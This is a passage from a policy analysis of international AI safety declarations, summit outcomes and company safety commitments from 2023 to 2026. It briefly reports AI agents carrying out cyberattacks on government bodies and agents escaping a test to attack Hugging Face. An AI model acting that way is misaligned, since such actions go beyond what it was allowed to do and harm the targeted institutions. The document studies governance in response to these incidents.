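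Both readings are partly right. Chinese researchers and leaders discuss extreme risks, and China endorsed the warning at Bletchley, so the emphasis on development doesn't come from ignorance or a refusal to discuss danger. But the programme China offers other countries reflects little of this concern. WAICO's three priorities are building capacity, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. None of them deals with frontier models, and WAICO's agreement mentions mitigating risks only in general terms. This gap matters more as Chinese models spread. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests.

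### Prestige or resources

Critics say inclusion texts bring prestige to their sponsors but do very little for the countries they are meant to help. The table shows who pays for each of the main announcements and who benefits.

| Announcement | Who pays | Most direct beneficiary | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| €109 billion for AI in France | Private investors | France | Many data-centre projects, at different stages |
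| Paris public-interest AI platform | No sum in the statement | People with poor access to AI | An agreement to launch it |
| Over $250 billion for infrastructure in India | Mainly private companies | India | Pledges, some lasting until 2035 |
| $1.1 billion for Indian start-ups | Indian government | Indian start-ups | An allocation |
| UN resolution on capacity-building | Nobody in particular | Developing countries | Encouragement to increase funding |
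| 5,000 training places | China | Developing countries | A five-year promise |
| Weather-warning system | China | 30 countries | A promise |
| Chinese open-weight models | Chinese developers | Anyone with enough computing power | Models available to download |

Nearly all the money went to the hosts, France and India, where investors put it into data centres because they expected a return. A country such as Togo or Lesotho gets nothing directly from these investments. Microsoft's plan to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 covers more countries, but it is also commercial and will tend to go where the customers are.

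When the General Assembly requested a report on the difficulties of developing countries, it told the Secretary-General to write it "within existing resources", meaning without additional funding. A UN report on funding capacity-building covers voluntary options, and it defines financing to include loans and guarantees as well as grants. A government that borrows to build a data centre gains access to computing power but has to repay the loan.

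Defenders reply that a declaration is meant to establish that unequal access is a problem for everyone, not to provide funding. Banks, ministries and UN agencies can then decide who pays. Developing countries have also spent years adopting technical rules that others wrote. Asia Times argues that an invitation to help write the rules for AI is worth accepting, even when Beijing offers it for its own reasons, though it agrees that governments will want to see China deliver before giving it much credit.

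This reply is fair for the first few years. A seat on a council requires little of a small country, which can use it to ask for training, better models in its own language or access to others' test results. The reply becomes less convincing with each new text that recognises the same gap. Governments have recognised it at the UN in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. The most useful thing poorer countries have received in that time is free models, which came from companies competing for users.

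The French and Indian gains also did not depend on leaving out frontier risk. Investors who wanted French electricity or Indian customers would hardly have withdrawn over a paragraph on testing dangerous models, and several of the companies that pledged money in New Delhi publish their own warnings about such models. A host might still worry that a summit about catastrophe would discourage business deals. That would be a reason to choose a cheerful programme, but it doesn't explain why the final texts leave out frontier risk.

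## What the backers of security and catastrophic-risk texts gained

The sponsors of texts on security and catastrophic risk mostly gained access to unreleased models, incident reports, and the leaders of a few companies and two large states. They had no investment totals like the billions in pledges that France and India could each announce around their summits. Access is harder to count than money, and it is hard to credit to a declaration because governments often obtained it through a separate arrangement at about the same time.

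### Britain

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, said in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He got a declaration that both the United States and China signed, and a public body that tests frontier models, but not a regulator.

Sunak launched that body, the AI Safety Institute, at the summit. It grew out of a taskforce he had set up earlier in 2023, so Britain would probably have had something like it without the declaration. The institute's access to models came from a separate agreement on the summit's second day, in which a smaller group of governments and leading developers said that governments should help test new models before and after release. The companies accepted this voluntarily, though the summit may have helped persuade them, since an executive who had come to appear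 beside heads of government would have found it awkward to refuse.

Three years later, the institute gives ministers technical advice from outside the developers. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models. It added, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read from the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament. Liam Byrne (2026), a member of the committee, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it Burnham, the Labour leader, credits Sunak, a Conservative, with creating a "global asset".

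In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers presented the change as a clearer focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change also suited relations with an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, though ministers did not give that as a reason.

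#### The plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he would seek common principles and standards to secure transparency and access, according to B.T.'s Danish report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

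By the end of November the plan had a name, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

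The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. If they accept, British testing methods could become the norm, which would give a country with few frontier developers of its own lasting influence.

The plan also lets the government postpone a difficult law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers have put international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this at the Labour conference, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence,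 since it lacked the energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. A better argument for negotiating abroad first is that most frontier developers are American, and a British law could reach them mainly through their business in Britain.

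Whether Britain gains an agreement depends on others. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as further obstacles. Burnham has already adjusted his vocabulary, telling the committee that "guardrails" was President Trump's word and that using it meant everyone was "talking the same language".

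### What governments mean by "security"

British ministers chose a word that other governments also use, but often for a different problem. At least three meanings are in circulation.

| Meaning | Source of the threat | Usual remedy | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from hostile use of AI | People who attack with AI tools | Stronger cyber defences | British rules on reporting cyberattacks |
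| Protection from insecure models | Models with weak safeguards, or that act outside their limits | Testing and shutdown mechanisms | Developers' promises in the Paris Call |
| National advantage | A rival country's progress in AI | Export controls and bans on foreign firms | American limits on chip exports to China |

Hostile use was the most immediate concern in London that November. Someone had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, although the investigation was not finished. He told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A cyber security bill would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within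 24 hours. The requirement would help whether attackers used frontier models or old ones, but it would not make any model safer.

The distinction also affects budgets. The government has added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office, whose announcement gave no breakdown. A large increase in spending on "AI security" could therefore include only a small increase for testing frontier models.

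Some incidents can be interpreted in two ways. Breese refers to reports that AI agents from American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Officials defending the network would see this as hostile use, while someone who tests models would see a failure of control, because the agents were acting unpredictably and may have attacked without anyone intending it.

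National advantage conflicts with the other meanings more directly. A detailed report on how a model's safeguards failed would help other countries protect themselves, but a government worried mainly about a rival would keep it secret, because the report would also reveal how capable the model is.

### The United States and China

Under President Biden, the United States gained influence over the early safety texts without hosting a summit. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven American developers, and the company pledges at Seoul the next year took a similar form. The administration announced its own safety institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes in San Francisco.

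Most of the duties in the security and catastrophic-risk texts fell on developers and were voluntary. That suited the American government, which wanted its companies to test their models but had no law requiring them to. This does not prove that American officials wrote the passages, since the British government did not want to regulate either.

At Bletchley, China mostly gained recognition as a country that others had to consult. It could help describe the dangers of frontier AI in a forum it did not control, and signing the declaration had no downside for it at home. But attending did not give China access to models, and it was not part of the second day's agreement on testing.

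#### Direct talks in 2026

President Trump's administration has valued freedom from commitments more than influence over shared texts. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi Jinping's. But in the same weeks, Trump's officials were negotiating with China about AI risks.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the effort. In mid-September he said he was open to discussing shared AI risks with China at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In Manhattan that Sunday, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks excluded chip export controls.

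Trump and Xi accepted the idea that week in Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two governments would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

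On 10 November, the day after he took part in Macron's meeting on the Paris Call, Bessent spoke in New York about relations with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Seven weeks earlier, the Nordic leaders had asked for testing before release and incident reports in a text that the United States did not sign. According to the same Straits Times article, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

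After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side explained how this would work. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) also noted that Washington was then strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

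These talks could be more useful than any of the declarations. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so an alert from one government to the other might stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, which a promise from fifty governments without such developers could not do. So far, the talks have produced only an expectation of exchanges about testing and a channel with no agreed rules for using it.

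The arrangement lets the United States discuss the most dangerous systems with its main competitor, keep its export controls, and avoid promising anything to its allies or the UN. Bessent's presence at the French meeting suggests that the United States can also follow what others are drafting without signing. But other governments may write standards that American companies have to meet abroad, with less American influence over the details.

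Here, unlike at Seoul, China gained equal treatment in talks about the risks of frontier models. Other countries gained much less. If an American model escaped control and the US government alerted China privately, officials in Norway or Canada might not be told.

### Countries that depend on other people's models

Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Singapore all supported the Call for Control. They host few frontier developers, so their regulators have little control over how companies train the most capable models, but their hospitals, ministries and power companies will use those models or have to withstand attacks from them. These countries can ask for the models to be tested and for warnings when something goes wrong, but they cannot inspect a developer unless the developer or its government lets them in.

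The Call's requests for outside testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution closely match this position. If the institution convened states whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, a small country would not have to wait for the United States or China to invite it.

Most of what these states have gained so far is in the Paris Call, which all of them except Singapore had signed by 10 November. According to the text on Government.nl, signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could include benchmarks, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. A country with a few good engineers and no agreement with a developer could learn a lot from these materials.

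The word "non-sensitive" limits this gain. Whoever holds a finding will probably decide whether it is sensitive, and the findings that matter most to a foreign health or defence ministry, such as how far a model can help to design a pathogen, are the most likely to stay secret. Britain's offer of help from its AI Security Institute might fill part of this gap for friendly governments, but it would also leave them dependent on Britain's relations with the companies.

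Some of these five countries are in a weaker position than others. Canada and Singapore have their own testing institutes, and the Canadian developer Cohere signed the Paris Call. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, although that advantage plays no part in either text. Norway and Finland have less to bargain with and have mainly gained a say in the agenda. The French text cites their Call as part of its groundwork.

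These governments give up little by demanding tests from other countries' companies, but their support for testing may still be sincere. A country that bears part of the risk and earns little of the profit has good reason to want stricter rules.

### France's change of position

In early 2025, the French organiser of the Paris summit dismissed catastrophic AI risks as science fiction. Twenty-one months later, President Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security", as Stanciuc reported, and hosted a declaration that named loss of control.

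The change was gradual. France agreed with Japan in April 2026 to cooperate on the safety and security of AI models, and the Paris Call refers to a meeting on AI at the G7 in Evian, which France chaired. Germany and Spain were already on the list when Stanciuc described the Call for Control on 22 September, but France joined only the next day, as the UN Security Council met to discuss AI.

A likely cause is the attack on Hugging Face by the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July. French entrepreneurs founded the company, and it has a large office in Paris, so after the attack a French official could hardly describe a loss of control as fiction. Competition for leadership may also have contributed. France had twice gathered world leaders on the subject, but Norway and Finland had now taken it up, and Britain had just announced its plan for the G20. No French official has directly supported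 either explanation, and both could be right.

Macron kept much of the economic argument from 2025, but he now held that people and companies would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. The Paris Call opens by describing AI as a driver of progress and says it aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". It also protects open-weight development, on which the French developer Mistral has built much of its business.

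France gained some of what it had missed in 2025. Britain signed this time, and so did Anthropic, whose chief executive had called the earlier summit a missed opportunity. Bessent took part, though his government did not sign. Macron exaggerated when he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" among about fifty participants. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) relayed the first Canadian list, which had only 20 signatories, four of them research or civil society groups.

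### What companies gain by signing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were the best-known of the ten companies on the first list. Google and Meta did not sign. The text offers no public subsidy, so the four companies' benefits have to come from the rules it might lead to or from the act of signing.

The first benefit the text offers is predictability. The participants' first point of consensus was the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". A developer that sells one model in forty countries would much prefer one set of tests, even a strict one, to forty. The plan for common technical standards could eventually provide that single set, especially since the signatories want to build on existing frameworks, several of which the large developers helped write.

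The text also mentions a related benefit, legal certainty. At present, a company could not easily estimate what it would owe, or to whom, if its model helped shut down a foreign power grid, so it would struggle to insure against this. Clearer law might increase the company's liability, but it would still help with planning, and the company might hope to influence where governments set the limit.

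Reputation probably mattered too. OpenAI had reason to show that it took control seriously after the July incident. Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious developer and had more to lose by staying away. Microsoft sells AI to governments and large businesses, the customers most likely to ask about safety. For Mistral, signing meant supporting its own president, and the wording on open-weight models gave it some protection. These are inferences from each company's situation, not reasons the companies gave.

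Google and Meta did not sign, but they may enjoy some of the same benefits. They can use any common standards that result from the text, and Google is still in contact with governments. Burnham spoke to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the same Saturday in November. The Paris Call also had an American competitor. In late September, leading technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Companies that want to appear responsible can therefore choose the least demanding pledge.

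### Whether catastrophic-risk language favours large companies

Critics of the AI industry often charge that the largest developers warn of catastrophe because the resulting rules would keep out competitors. They argue that fixed costs burden small companies more. If outside testing costs $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on one test, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10 percent. If every developer has to pass the same tests, the start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company.

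Rules can also favour incumbents when they match what incumbents already do. The Paris Call's qualified wording on independent evaluation lets a company with existing arrangements continue as before, while a newcomer has to build them.

Open-weight developers have another reason to worry in Burnham's statement to the Liaison Committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Somebody would have to decide who the good actors are, and a strict version of the idea would suit companies that keep their models on their own servers.

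The duties themselves are the main evidence on the other side. Both autumn texts address developers of frontier models, so a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would have no duties under them. The burden falls on the companies that release the most capable systems most often. Under the Call for Control, a bad test result could delay a product these companies had spent billions on. Disclosing known risks also gives customers, competitors and injured people's lawyers information that a company would usually prefer to keep private.

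Limiting the duties to frontier models still leaves a barrier at the point where a smaller company is about to catch up, which is where an incumbent would most want one. A government could reduce this effect by paying for the tests or by letting a public institute run them, as the British offer of independent evaluation might allow.

The list of signatories gives the critics only weak support. Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs signed the Paris Call. If it were mainly a way to exclude rivals, smaller developers like these should have stayed away, and Google and Meta should have been keen to sign. However, Black Forest Labs gave up little by signing, because it makes image models and may never count as a frontier developer. Burnham's account is somewhat more helpful. He said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed because even they were becoming worried.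 They may have been sincerely concerned or trying to shape the rules early, and a company can easily have both motives.

The charge that these texts favor incumbents fits vague texts better than demanding ones. When a company can satisfy a declaration with its existing practices, it gains a reputation for responsibility while changing almost nothing. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Requiring outside tests above a fixed capability threshold, and publicly funding each company's first few, would remove much of the incumbents' advantage. It would also cost the largest developers far more than anything they have signed so far.

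## What governments and companies did afterwards

The Paris Call is less than a month old, so nobody can yet judge whether its signatories will keep their promises. The earlier summit texts are between nine months and three years old, and some of their promises are specific enough to check. Signatories have kept several of these. Most of those they kept were tasks that one organisation could carry out with little help, and governments had often planned them before the summit.

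### Promises that can be checked

The table covers the declarations and the separate agreements from the same summits. Two of the best-known results of the Bletchley summit, the shared science report and government testing of new models, come from separate agreements, not the declaration.

| Text or summit | Promise | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Meet again | 2024 | Kept, in Seoul in May 2024 |
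| Bletchley, separate statement | A shared report on the science of AI safety | The next summit | Kept, with an interim edition in 2024 and full ones in 2025 and 2026 |
| Bletchley, second-day agreement | Government testing of new models before and after release | None | Partly kept, where companies allow it |
| Seoul leaders | A network for the science of AI safety | None | Kept, under a new name |
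| Seoul ministers | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit, February 2025 | Missed, and still no joint thresholds |
| Seoul, company pledges | Publish a safety framework | The Paris summit, February 2025 | 12 of 20 companies by December 2025 |
| Paris 2025 statement | Start the UN's scientific panel and dialogue | None | Kept, with both set up in August 2025 |
| Paris 2025 statement | An energy observatory | None | Kept, by the International Energy Agency in April 2025 |
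| Paris 2025 statement | Observatories on AI and work | None | Unclear |
| Paris 2025 statement | A public-interest AI platform | None | Started, with unclear results |
| New Delhi Declaration | Trusted AI Commons | None | Unclear |
| New Delhi Declaration | Charter on access to AI resources | None | A voluntary text, with unclear use |
| Call for Control | Explore an international institution | None | No institution yet |
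| Paris Call | A common evaluation framework and a public repository | None | Too early to judge |

Signatories clearly kept five of these promises. In most of these cases, a single government or organisation had the money and authority to act on its own. For example, South Korea could host a summit, and the International Energy Agency could collect figures on data centres.

The ministers' promise in Seoul was harder to keep because dozens of governments had to agree on how much risk was too much. Since they missed the deadline, companies and individual legislatures have set their own limits. A California law of September 2025 comes fairly close to a threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the definition covers only the harm, and developers still decide which abilities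 would make a model likely to cause it.

The public-interest platform from the Paris summit became a partnership called Current AI. In June 2025, G7 leaders listed it among their AI initiatives for development, according to the statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is evidence that the partnership existed four months after the summit, but not that it had helped anyone.

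The New Delhi promises are the hardest to check, because it is difficult to think of an outcome that would break them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes both the Trusted AI Commons and the access charter as voluntary, and neither came with a date or a minimum number of users.

### The science report and the network of institutes

At Bletchley, governments asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what researchers know about the most capable AI systems. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that an interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before the next summit. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments.

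The report is the only product of Bletchley to continue through every later summit, including two whose declarations hardly mentioned frontier risk. One reason is that it has never depended on those declarations. Britain's institute provides the secretariat, and Bengio and his co-writers do not have to negotiate their findings with 86 countries.

The network of safety institutes required more cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed its members as the ten countries from the Seoul leaders' session and the EU's AI Office. By the network's first meeting, in November 2024, Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. Members compared their tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and have since run more joint exercises.

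Governments have since renamed the network. The Paris Call, as published by Government.nl, refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The call's signatories gave the network the modest role of helping to make test methods and results easier to compare across regions. In 2026, G7 digital ministers also supported making AI risk assessment frameworks more comparable, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

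The new name leaves out "safety", as the American and British institutes had done in 2025. It also describes the network's work fairly well, since members mostly compare measurements. The change is weak evidence that anyone stopped testing for dangerous capabilities.

Belfield's essay gives a better measure of progress. It proposed five steps towards an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would run the first evaluations of frontier models, develop the network, agree on safeguards at the AI summits, monitor whether countries kept to them, and then try out inspections of data centres. Governments had taken the first two steps by December 2026. The third depended on the summits, which turned to other subjects around when it was due.

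### What signatories did at home

The next table compares seven signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The budgets are from the early period and come mostly from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

| Signatory | Testing body | Law relevant to frontier models | Already under way before Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, November 2023, now the AI Security Institute; £100 million until 2030 | Promised in 2024, not introduced | A government taskforce |
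| United States | AI Safety Institute, November 2023, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; $10 million for 2024/25 | State laws in California and New York | Voluntary company pledges |
| European Union | AI Office, early 2024; €46.5 million to set it up | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | The AI Act |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Several draft laws |
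| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024; budget unclear | A law to promote AI, May 2025, without penalties | The G7's Hiroshima process |
| India | AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | None; voluntary guidelines | Plans for public computing power |
| China | An association of research bodies | Registration and security reviews, August 2023 | The 2023 rules |

AI safety institutes are the clearest change since 2023. Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese ones as technical government bodies that focus on testing advanced models, for example to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None of the three has regulatory powers, so they can tell a minister that a model is dangerous but can't order a company to withhold it. Araujo and colleagues also report complaints that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies and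 may be too close to the companies whose models they test.

#### Britain and the United States

Britain has followed through on testing more than on legislation. The government still hasn't introduced the law on frontier AI that Labour promised in 2024. The Bletchley Declaration left national rules to each government, so this doesn't breach it.

The American institute started with about a dozen staff. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and in June his administration renamed the institute. It still tests models, but without the reporting requirement that had supported it.

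Two American states then passed the kind of law that the federal government had not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and has a higher maximum fine for repeat offences, $3 million compared with $1 million in California.

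The strongest American follow-through on frontier risk came from these two states, neither of which had signed a declaration. The federal government, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, was losing interest at the time.

#### The EU and Asia

The EU has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show compliance. As Zhang and colleagues explain, companies that follow the code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In November 2025 the European Commission moved to delay other parts of the Act.

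South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government has postponed fines for at least a year, so it is too soon to tell how strictly it will apply the law.

India set up its institute as a network of universities and research bodies. India's November 2025 guidelines recommend using existing laws instead of writing a new one for AI. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues suggested that a second group of institutes might give innovation and benefits more weight alongside safety, which could appeal to developing countries. They mentioned India as a possible example, and its approach is close to that description.

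China already required companies to register public-facing AI models and pass security assessments before release. Its regulators have since added a standard with 31 categories of risk, guidelines for AI emergencies and new language on AI in the Cybersecurity Law. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these measures mainly address content and ordinary security harms. But the official, nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. China didn't sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which named the same dangers.

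#### Money

Governments spend much less on safety institutes than on getting people to use AI. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists C$925.6 million for public computing power and C$174 million over three years for AI adoption programmes. The comparison is a little unfair because supercomputers cost much more than researchers, and a safety institute can use public computers too. Still, the G7's promises on adoption had large budgets behind them, at least in Canada.

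### What the compliance scores count

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto regularly measure whether governments keep their summit promises, including those on AI. Student and volunteer analysts select some of the promises from each summit, look for public evidence of action over roughly the next year, and score each member.

A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for doing the opposite. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) converts a score *S* into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1). A government that partly complies with everything gets 50 percent, so the averages look higher than the share of promises that governments keep in full. Rapson and Kirton (2024) put that share at 62 percent for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20.

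*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reports average compliance of 92 percent with the G7's AI promises since 2018, compared with 78 percent for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the AI average comes from only four assessments, including one about retraining workers and another about rallying support for an existing AI partnership. *G7 France*, the Évian Summit volume, gives an average of 74 percent over 22 assessments of digital promises in general, so the AI figure may fall as analysts assess more promises.

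| Summit | Promise assessed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and discussion on AI governance | 100% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 | AI that fosters inclusion and equal opportunity at work | 94% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain AI adoption programmes for small firms | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The perfect G20 score is the least informative, since all 20 members received it, including the United States, China and Russia. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) required a government to promote international cooperation and further discussion of AI governance, and verbal affirmation could count towards the first. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility, a regional conference and the General Assembly's adoption of the American-sponsored AI resolution.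 A government could therefore partly fulfil its nonbinding G20 commitment by joining the consensus on that resolution, which was also nonbinding.

The G7 standard was stricter. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required at least four strong actions for full marks on the promise on AI at work, such as funding research on AI and jobs or starting retraining programmes. It counted attending meetings and expressing support as weak actions. France got only partial credit. But a retraining programme counted whether or not the government had planned it before the summit, so even a strict score does not measure how much the promise changed what governments did.

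None of these four promises concerns frontier risk. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148 promises made at Kananaskis, including the two on AI in the table, but none on dangerous models. The summit produced little on that subject for them to choose from. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from its discussions. None of the 13 promises that Wu and Kaur assessed from the 2024 G20 summit concerns AI.

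The scores are more useful for showing how much follow-through depends on who is in office. Rudolph and MacKellar report that the American average for the 2024 G7 promises fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent by May 2025. President Trump took office between those dates. Every other member's score rose or stayed the same.

### The Seoul company commitments

The Seoul summit also produced the most precise promise about frontier risk, which came from companies. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British and South Korean governments announced the names of the companies that had signed. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not keep a model's risk below the threshold, it would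 not develop or deploy that model. Each company would also publish a safety framework on these points by the summit in France.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the results. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Several companies published their safety frameworks that same week.

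In December 2025, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The usual count of eight companies that have not met the commitment includes IBM and Samsung.

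All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Among the other 17 companies, the rate of publication was 71 percent.

#### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework was only the first part of what the signatories promised. METR also compared the contents of the 12 frameworks, and the table's last column gives each result as a share of all 20 signatories.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Share of all signatories |
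|---|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 | 60% |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 | 55% |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 35% |

Only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework, by contrast, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. A company could prevent all of these serious harms and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

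Some frameworks have changed how companies act. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold for dangerous capability, so it released the model with the stronger protections its policy called for, including better security against theft.

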